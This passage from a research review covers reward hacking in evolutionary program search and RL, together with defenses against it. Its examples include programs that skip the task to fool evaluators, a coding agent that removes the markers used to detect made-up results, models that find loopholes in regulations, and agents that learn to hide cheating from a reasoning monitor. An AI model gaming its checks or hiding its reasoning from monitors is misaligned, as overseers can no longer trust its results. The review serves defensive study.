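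Two other evaluators had flaws. In the broadcast task, a program could supply its own figures for the cost of network links and receive a price far below the true one. Rerunning such a program reproduces the false price, so the audit had to compare the program's network with the real one. Removing the program with a false price that led the EvoX runs lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. In server scheduling, some programs answered only 2% of requests, and one of these would have scored highest in 22 of 120 runs if the comparison hadn't excluded them from the start. The two mathematical evaluators checked the finished answers, and the audit found no exploits there.

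### Where the case against evolution is weaker

Oved and colleagues call evolution's advantage "often an accounting artifact", but in their results the audit, which removed exploits, mattered more than the accounting. With exploits removed, evolution's average lead across the 15 pairs was 8.5% at equal proposals and 6.9% at equal tokens, so counting tokens removed about a fifth of the lead. Eleven of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal proposals, and counting tokens added only one more.

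A small percentage lead can also be a large improvement. On circle packing, where scores are around 2.6, a 4% lead is about 0.1, while AlphaEvolve and the best later systems differ by only about 0.0001. Evolution's lead was statistically significant on 14 of the 15 pairs, but on server scheduling it was too small to matter.

The comparison also stopped at a point that favored sampling. The budget for 8,000 samples was equal to that for about 1,400 proposals, or seven full runs, so the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Doubling the number of samples at the end improved the results by between 0% (circle packing) and 3.6% (the broadcast task). Evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have widened its lead.

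The choice of model matters even more. On the broadcast task, evolution was roughly level with sampling when both used gpt-5-mini, but more than 50% ahead when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs also produced no transaction-scheduling exploits. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at improving programs in a search. Results from one model are therefore not enough to conclude that evolution has no advantage on a task. A designer can first run a small comparison with the intended model, giving both methods equal tokens and checking the winning programs from each.

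### Keeping only the best program

Evolution and independent sampling are not the only options. A search can keep the best program it has found and ignore the rest. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, test this approach:

1. Ask the model for many separate edits of the current best program, such as 512.
2. Run each edited program once.
3. If the best new program scores at least as high as the current one, put it in its place.
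4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The method has no archive, islands or reward for variety. It also reuses the current program's score instead of retesting the program, which would be risky with a noisy evaluator. Here the evaluators check mathematical constructions, so a lucky result is still valid.

On circle packing, hill sampling reached 2.635983 in under five hours on eight graphics processors, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping functions. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers, it reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score and did no better than repeatedly editing the original program. Beck and colleagues then tried adding other mechanisms on the Erdős problem, such as keeping several top programs, choosing diverse parents and running separate subpopulations. None gave a significant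 improvement, and most made the results worse.

These results are good evidence that a simple search can compete with elaborate ones, but the circle-packing record means little. It exceeds the previous published record by less than one hundred-millionth, and Beck and colleagues warn that at this precision the order of arithmetic operations can decide whether a packing counts as valid. The comparisons used three runs per method and matched the number of model responses, not tokens. The sixfold gap that Oved and colleagues found probably doesn't apply here, though, because the repeated-sampling prompts usually contained a program too.

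The simpler method also needed many more samples. Its record took 14 rounds of 512 responses, or 7,168 in total, whereas ShinkaEvolve needed 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve on the same problem. The more elaborate methods may therefore still be worthwhile when each program takes a long time to test.

### The best of 30 search designs

The winner's curse applies to search methods as much as to the programs they find. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 ways of organizing a program search, using four models on three mathematical problems and over 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline was nearly the same as hill sampling. They built the more complex designs one component at a time and ran each design five times for each combination of model and problem.

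The best design edited the top program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the rest of the time. Taken alone, it looked convincingly better than the baseline, with a p-value of 0.023, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the two were equally good. But it was the best of 30 designs. If none was truly better than the baseline and the tests were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one p-value this low. After Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.678, and no design was significantly better than the baseline overall.

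The full versions of OpenEvolve ranked lowest. Every design got the same number of responses, which didn't account for OpenEvolve's longer prompts, so a comparison by tokens would probably have put it further behind. However, the budgets were small, at 160 to 1,600 responses per run, and it is easy to miss a modest improvement with only five runs. The results don't prove that all the designs are equally good, and some did clearly better than the baseline with a particular model on a particular problem.

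Gupta and colleagues suggest starting several designs and dropping the weak ones during the run. In simulations based on their recorded runs, the best schedule started 12 designs and kept five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs on the same budget and 84.54% for five random designs run to the end.

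That schedule is the best of many, so its measured lead is probably a little too high. Every schedule in the main comparison beat both alternatives, which is more persuasive. But nearly two thirds of the best schedule's gain over the baseline came from the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, where the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. With the next-smallest model on the same problem, the score fell from 56.1% to 52.4%.

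## How selection spreads strategies that game the score

Retesting a winning strategy exposes a lucky score but not an exploit, because an exploit scores just as well every time. An exploit wins only if some proposal contains it and selection then passes it on. How likely a system is to find one depends heavily on how many proposals it makes, and how fast the exploit then spreads depends on how its score compares with those of the other strategies.

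### Discovery

If a system's proposals are independent, its chance of finding an exploit follows the same formula as pass@k, with exploits replacing right answers. If one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit, a search of 150 proposals finds one 14% of the time, and a search of 8,000 finds one more than 99.9% of the time. A designer who tests the evaluator on 100 sample programs has a 90% chance of missing the same flaw. A search that draws millions of samples, as FunSearch did, will probably find a flaw that only one proposal in a million exploits.

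Proposals in an evolutionary search aren't independent, since most are edits of programs already in the population. The search may find an exploit much sooner than the formula suggests if one small edit to a popular parent produces it. But it may never find an exploit that needs several edits if they lower the score until the last one is made.

### Spread

A system that draws independent samples and never copies any keeps producing exploits at the same rate, one in 1,000, though the winner it returns may still be an exploit. Copying makes exploits common. In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of two, a single exploit with the top score is expected to spread to 3% of the population after five generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. RLVR can also spread an exploit when J is high on average.

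Once exploits are common, a program that does the task as intended gains little by improving. Raising its score from 80 to 85 would normally let it produce more offspring, but it will produce few if most of its rivals score 100.

### The strength of best-of-n selection

The simplest form of selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the winners and the original answers:

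ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n.

The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Picking the best of 100 answers takes about 3.6 nats, and each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. The formula assumes no two answers tie.

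An invented example shows how this can affect true quality. The true quality of honest answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator gives each one a score equal to its true quality. One answer in 1,000 is an exploit, with a true quality of 0 and a score that varies randomly by a tiny amount around 10.

| Answers to choose from | Selection strength in nats | Chance that they include an exploit | Winner's average true quality |
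|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The winner's true quality peaks when there are about 130 answers to choose from, then falls as the number grows. Its average score keeps rising, so the decline can't be seen from the score alone.

### Light and heavy tails

A score is S = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the evaluator's error. A very high score can come from high quality, a large error or both. Which is most likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

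Suppose a strategy's score is its quality V plus an error X, and the strategy scores 10. V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X follows the same curve, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. If X is instead always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5.

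An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when a system keeps only strategies above a score threshold and raises that threshold indefinitely. Their proofs assume that V and X are independent:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large errors, the average true quality of the survivors falls back to its level before selection.
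- If large errors become rare faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true quality of the survivors grows without limit.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a language model on scores from a *reward model*, which has learned from people's comparisons of answers. The safeguard, also used in many versions of GRPO, penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting behavior, as measured by KL divergence. This penalty may not help if the errors in the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed.

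If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, a model could raise its average score by at least 10 by producing an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers, with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Producing an error above a million once in 100,000 answers would raise the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. For comparison, picking the better of two answers takes 0.19 nats. Nearly all the model's other answers would stay the same, so its true quality would barely change. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but whether training leads to one depends on how the training proceeds.

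They examined open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores from one model, Starling 7B, were roughly bell-shaped across 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. A model that used the best input they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points, at a divergence of 13.35 nats, which is as much selection as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers. Both tests suggest light tails, although a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is also light-tailed.

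The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate it. The invented example above also violates it. Its errors are never much larger than 10, so their tail isn't heavy, but true quality still collapses because the answers with the large error are never good. Many exploits in program search are like this, since there is no reason to expect a program that skips the task to be good at it.

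### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as fitted constants, the gain in true reward was

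- for best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost at four times as many nats as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the shrinkage formula applies, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that a different kind of error must be involved.

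Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for the true reward.

The newest work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how much selection a given amount of data can support. It starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at best the data can be used to identify the best of those. The best of m draws from a bell curve is typically no more than √(2·ln m) standard deviations above the average. A selection strength of K nats also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. The number of answers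 worth choosing from therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the gain grows very slowly.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true gain closely followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). If the two were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise the gain by only 40%.

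The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. It gives an upper limit on the gain at the peak but doesn't predict how far true quality falls after that.

### Exploits that evolved

In evolutionary search, one lineage often finds a single flaw in the scoring, and its descendants inherit the strategy that exploits it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior in learning systems, more than half of them new and told by the researchers involved. It is a sequel to a collection that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020.

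In one story from the earlier collection, researchers wanted to block every mutation that made self-copying digital organisms replicate faster. They tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to respond to the particular inputs of the test environment by halting replication. Any mutant that stopped there passed the test, however fast it replicated elsewhere.

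Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A prompt's fitness was the probability, according to a reward model, that the answer was unsafe. The search also exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Some of the evolved prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the reward model classified safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

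Measures of variety can have flaws too. ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles, also keeps a MAP-Elites archive, with a cell for each combination of skills that a puzzle might require. One language model wrote the puzzles and a second labeled the skills they needed. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed complex skills, even above simple scripts that needed none of them. The second model copied the lists, so a collection of similar puzzles looked varied.

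Physical hardware offers even more ways to game a score. In an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an evolutionary algorithm had to build a circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The winning circuit scored nearly perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough to pass a test that lasted only two thousandths of a second.

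The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, also produced a false success. The goal in this case was to stop agents from making up the results of software tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect made-up results. The system's record of code changes showed the removal.

### An exploit displaces an honest leader

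Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe in unusual detail how an exploit takes over. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read, and this cache can take up a lot of memory. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which tokens to drop from the cache. A program's score was the language model's accuracy on reading tasks after most of its cache had been removed.

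Two of four runs scored 95.6, the same as with no compression, although the programs were supposed to discard 83% of the cache. Poudel and colleagues then recorded which tokens the programs kept and found that they had kept all of them. A mutation had deleted the few characters of code that cut the ranked list down to the permitted length. Like the scheduler that handled only three transactions, these programs scored well because they skipped the difficult part of the task.

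The exploit had made the two programs look identical. With the missing code restored and 88% of the cache discarded, one had a mediocre score of 68.2 and the other a very bad score of 27.0. The best policy from the project scored 84.6.

A similar failure occurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the leading program scored 90.7 without gaming the score. At iteration 1,264, a program from a different lineage took the lead with 95.6, again by returning every token. The search did not keep the earlier leader, but Poudel and colleagues report it as the run's real result.

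The language model that wrote the edits had no instruction to leave that part of the code alone. Comments in the file marked the editable section, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and its software did not enforce them. The evaluator did not enforce the length of the list either.

The flaw also made the exploit unusually hard to dislodge. A program that keeps every token gets the same score whatever formula it uses to rank them, so edits to the formula cannot hurt it, whereas a bad edit can drastically lower the score of a program that does compress. In terms of Eigen's error threshold, the exploit has high fitness and is copied very reliably. A new program that compresses could also hardly replace it in the archive, because it would have to beat the score for no compression.

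### Finding loopholes in regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how well several kinds of search find loopholes in rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 came from real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 had planted loopholes, and 20 moved the planted loopholes into fictional worlds. A language model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan for scoring well. A second model translated the plan into actions and worked out the score. Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a rule against it and the search continued.

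The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the updated rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

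Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, where 91% of the strategies it produced matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolutionary search. It had no clear advantage in environments with planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these environments concentrates on one loophole, so little is left to find after the early successes.

The untrained model found more than half of the real loopholes in a single batch of attempts. These loopholes were publicly documented, so the model may have encountered them before the experiment. Each new rule also described a loophole that had just worked, which hinted at what to look for. The results are good evidence that a model asked only to score well will find loopholes, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the best way to find new ones.

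Liu and colleagues also asked models for loopholes directly, but only to measure how often the models refused. The models often refused direct requests but very rarely refused when the task was to maximize a score, even though the resulting plans exploited the same kinds of gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many loopholes models would find if asked directly.

### Whether stronger proposers make it worse

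A stronger proposer can find exploits that a weaker one would miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent, guided by a language model's judgments of progress, seemed to succeed 40% of the time, far more than earlier methods. Recordings of its games showed that it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Every monster then kept changing its appearance, and the evaluator recorded a success whenever one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. No earlier algorithm tested on the task had found this flaw.

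Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue on theoretical grounds that such problems grow with a system's capabilities. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. This resembles the invented best-of-n example, where choosing from 130 answers was better than choosing from 10 or 10,000. How far the argument applies to real systems depends on how well they meet its conditions.

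Some measurements suggest that larger models don't game the score more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model to select answers. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between score and true reward was nearly the same, although the researchers had expected the larger model to go wrong sooner. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only two sizes of a model family that is now very old.

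In the loophole study, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters found 51.9% and 51.6% of the real loopholes. The main model, with 30 billion, found 61.3%, but size may not explain the difference, because that model belongs to an earlier generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

Greater skill can also make an exploit less attractive. In Minecraft, an agent trained on a wide range of human gameplay found a way to trigger the reward for crafting an item without making it. An agent trained only on the opening minutes of games, where people reliably make basic tools, did not learn to do this. Fake items can't be used to make better ones, so an agent that already knows how to craft real items can earn more by doing so. This protection disappears if the exploit earns the highest possible score.

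Poudel and colleagues recommend using stronger reasoning models to write edits because they expect such models to respect restrictions that the software doesn't enforce. This expectation is reasonable, but they present it as advice, not as a measured effect. A model that understands the designer's intention may avoid an obvious exploit and still find a subtle one that looks like a legitimate solution.

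### Whether learned gaming carries over

An exploit in a program database usually works on only one evaluator. For example, a program that keeps every token gains nothing by doing so on a task with no token limit. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so what the model learns from one flawed evaluator can affect how it approaches tasks scored by others.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model only on the real regulations and then giving it the planted loopholes, which it had not seen. Versions saved partway through training found more of these loopholes than models trained directly on the planted environments did. The best version beat those models by more than 15 points on both sets and also scored higher than every method in the table.

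That lead is probably somewhat overstated, because it comes from the best of several saved versions. It is also unclear whether the model carried over better skills in reading rules and planning, which would help with many tasks, or a habit of looking for loopholes. All the test environments rewarded loopholes, so the results show that the model got better at finding them, but not whether it would choose one when an honest plan scored equally well.

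In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when language models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, they also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. If this happens generally, the score on the original task understates the damage, because some of the harm appears in behavior the score doesn't measure.

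## What keeps exploits from taking over

Designers can counter exploits at every stage of the selection loop, from testing the evaluator before a run to limiting how strongly the system selects. Most remedies make exploits rarer, but an exploit that gets through can still spread, so it matters which ones each remedy misses.

### Reviewing the evaluator before a run

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before starting a search, users could test their evaluator in a short local run. A critique agent, a language model with a list of known loopholes, also reviewed the setup. Fixing a mistake at this stage takes little time or compute, whereas a full search can take days and thousands of calls to the model.

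The critique agent caught many common loopholes, but exploits still appeared often during the search. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list that reported a false length. Users often started with a short exploratory run, watched for cheating, corrected the evaluator and restarted. These findings come from interviews and usage records, not from a comparison of searches with and without the critique agent, so they don't show how much the agent helped.

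Designers can also *fuzz* an evaluator, which means feeding it many odd or malformed answers to see which ones it wrongly accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for programs that evaluate mathematics, code and calls to software tools. It runs each answer through both a faulty evaluator and a strict one and records where their results differ.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

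A list of a judge's flaws isn't enough to predict which one a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this problem in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using GRPO training with a language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model to be trained produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of answers that earn a reward through that pattern.

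Suppose a training step uses 256 answers. A pattern that makes up 4% of them and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. One that always fools the judge but makes up only 0.3% of the answers earns fewer than one. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate took hold first. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which would take hold first in only six.

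Blocking the pattern that the judge accepts most often may therefore be the wrong repair. Lyu and colleagues did this in two repeat runs, and the same exploit still won. In two others they blocked the winning exploit. Exploitation then began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also finds that the choice of repair matters. Two corrections that removed the same number of a marker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

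The prediction has been tested on only one small model so far. That model almost never produced the 14 patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them in an earlier stage of training. A larger model may find an exploit that nobody has listed.

### Checks that a strategy can't alter

The simplest protection at the scoring stage is to prevent strategies from changing the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a language model improves the instructions and tools of another model. The first model can read past scores and even expected answers, but it can't access the code that calculates the scores. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies ways to suppress cheating inside a model, notes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

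Write protection doesn't stop every exploit. The list with the false length worked without changing the evaluator's code, because the evaluator used the length supplied by the list itself. Copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them would prevent this.

A strategy can also pass a check by reading an answer the evaluator has left in memory. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives an example with *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The evaluator computes the correct answer with a reference program. If it frees the memory holding that answer before the kernel runs, the kernel can request new memory, receive the same block with the answer still in it, and pass without computing anything. The remedy is to keep the reference answer in memory until the check is over. The paper's system also inspects each kernel's code before compiling it and treats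 instructions in the prompt as guidance rather than enforcement.

Many exploits work because nobody wrote down the rule they break. After their evolved programs kept every token in the cache, Poudel and colleagues added a check that the list of kept tokens had exactly the permitted length.

When the exact rule is hard to state, a designer can reject implausible scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes programs that searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and used them to pick the best answer. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01 and these exploits usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a limit would discard a real breakthrough that scored above it, and it misses exploits with modest scores.

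### Running a program again

Rerunning a winning program helps only if the new test differs from the old one. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task in which a kernel had to replace negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so a kernel that returned its input unchanged passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as the original. The kernel also contained a correct version of the calculation for other inputs. A single negative number among the inputs would have exposed the shortcut or triggered the correct code.

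Stricter tests can lower the winning score. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), the leading kernel for one task ran at 1.62 times the baseline speed but failed on extreme inputs, so the researchers replaced it with a reliable one that ran at about 0.48 times the baseline. An outside site later marked all 235 of the project's final kernels correct. This is good evidence of their reliability, although the researchers had rehearsed the site's checks before submitting.

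*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checks kernels as they run and has a language model analyze their code. Together, these methods rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reason, in 259 cases, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Lower precision can be a sensible trade-off in some applications, so whether a program counts as an exploit can depend on rules that the designer has to state.

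### Comparing instead of scoring

An evaluator can limit the damage from an absurd score by comparing two strategies instead of giving each an absolute score. In circle packing, where legitimate programs reach about 2.636, some of Vesper's programs scored more than 10 billion. Fitness-proportional selection would give one such program practically all the offspring, while a comparison would record only that it won, regardless of the margin.

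Comparing answers can also help when a judge's absolute scores are unreliable for unusual answers, which is why Rainbow Teaming switched to a judge that compares pairs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar changes in training image generators, where pairwise preferences gave more stable signals than absolute scores.

The drawback is that a win doesn't show how large the improvement was. A judge can also be wrong, so an exploit that wins every comparison can still take over. The survey cites attacks in which instructions hidden in an answer made a language-model judge give the verdict the attacker chose.

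### Barring suspects from reproducing

Vesper acts at the selection stage. After a program gets its score, a separate language-model agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the check with two models, each with and without access to records of past trials. The table gives averages over two runs, except for the last column, which gives the best score from either run, excluding scores above 3.

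| Model | Access to records | Hack check | Programs | Flagged | Best plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
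| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check helped the stronger model, but it never raised the best plausible score. A simple score limit of 3 did just as well. That limit was easy to choose because the best possible packing is known to score close to 2.636. The check would be more useful on a problem where nobody knows what a good score is.

The exploits did surprisingly little harm. Each island held at most five programs, and the system took 70% of its parents from the top fifth, which is a single program, so an exploit in first place would have been the parent of most new programs on its island. Perhaps the agents wrote legitimate programs even when the parent was an exploit, or the better of the two runs had few exploits.

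With the stronger model, there were about a quarter fewer programs for the same number of tokens when the check was used. With the weaker model, the check found nothing to remove, and scores were lower. The number of programs fell by only 3 to 8%, so chance probably explains part of that difference. The results don't include a false-alarm rate, so some of the flagged programs may not have been exploits.

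### Penalties and false alarms

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) penalizes suspected exploits during reinforcement learning. The model writes programs for machine-learning tasks, and early versions sometimes shuffled the sample answers and submitted those. To prevent this, a language-model judge reads each program before it runs. If it detects cheating, the program doesn't run and gets a reward of −0.5. Programs that pass get between 0 and 1.

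Checking first saves the time spent running cheating programs. The penalty also gives the model something to learn from when no program succeeds. If half of a group cheats and the other half fails honestly with a reward of 0, the average reward is −0.25, so training makes the honest failures more likely. But a false alarm gives an honest program a lower reward than a failed one. In describing the check, *Frontis-MA1* gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with training without the check.

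*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a detector that flags an experience as suspicious if the reward differs greatly from what the agent predicted. Discarding every flagged experience kept the agent from reaching the best performance, because real discoveries also bring unexpected rewards. A better method forecast what the agent would learn from each flagged experience and rejected only the harmful ones. It performed about as well as checking every experience and took less computation.

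### Selecting for what the detector misses

Once a detector's verdict affects selection, strategies compete partly on how well they pass the detector. In tournaments of two, a rare exploit with the top score doubles its copies each generation. If the detector catches each copy with probability d and caught copies cannot reproduce, the growth factor becomes 2(1 − d).

The exploit dies out if the detector catches more than half of its copies. Stronger selection requires a better detector. With tournaments of seven, the exploit would multiply by seven if no copies were caught, so the detector has to catch more than 86% of them.

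Now suppose the detector catches 99% of one kind of exploit but only 10% of another. The first kind shrinks to a fiftieth of its size each generation, while the second grows by 80%. Starting from one copy in 1,000, the second kind makes up about 30% of the population after ten generations, compared with 64% without a detector. A high average detection rate doesn't help much if the detector usually misses one kind. A fixed rule can be even worse because it treats every exact copy the same way, so an exploit it misses spreads at full speed.

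The same thing can happen inside a language model. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only their actions. When training also rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, some learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Some successes are hard to interpret. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) ran a check for cheating during training, and the share of cheating kernels fell from about 20% to about 3%. If the same check also produced those figures, part of the fall could be a shift toward exploits the check doesn't detect.

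### Checks kept out of selection

A held-back check scores strategies without affecting their weights, so no strategy gains from fooling it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a strict program marked every answer in the regular tests, but only the language-model judge gave rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly trains a model on a faulty marker's rewards while an exact marker scores every answer, so the gap between their scores is visible at every step.

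The training score can't reveal the gap between accepted and correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the marker accepted more and more answers in every case. The answers became more correct when training began from one starting point, but less correct throughout the recorded period when it began from another.

A designer with an exact marker would normally use it to set the rewards, so a held-back check is most useful when the better test is slow or requires people. The check doesn't have to cover every answer, because a random sample of 200 estimates the share of correct answers with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

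A second check on results has to have different flaws from the evaluator, or it will accept the same exploits. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, recommends rescoring results with a panel of evaluators that training never used. It also warns that an evaluator that was accurate before training may not stay accurate once a system has optimized against it.

Even a held-back check loses value as designers act on its results. The loss is slow, because picking the best of 20 runs by the check applies about 2 nats of selection, compared with 8.2 for picking the best of 10,000 answers. But many rounds of corrections and restarts can still favor whatever the check misses. Designers can slow the loss further by using a failed check to find and repair the flaw instead of adding the check to the score.

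### Updating the evaluator

Designers can also repair the evaluator while the search continues. *CompoundingKernel* reports catching exploits during the search and adding checks before submitting any kernels. If a system stores old scores, designers also need to retest the whole population after each repair. Otherwise an old exploit keeps its high score and goes on producing offspring.

A learned reward model needs updating even if nobody has found an exploit, because training makes the language model's answers less like those the reward model learned from. Wang and colleagues review methods that retrain the reward model on new answers, including some that train it specifically against the exploits the language model is finding. Repeated retraining can reduce the loss of true quality, but in one study they cite, it did so only with particular choices of data and update method.

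The evaluator and the model can also converge on the same mistake, especially if one model both writes and judges the answers. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which rewards only from the model often failed to produce a reliable judge, so the system still needed data from people. They also doubt that fixed collections of known exploits test detectors well, because a detector can catch old exploits and miss new ones. They recommend training models to invent new exploits for testing.

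### Limiting selection

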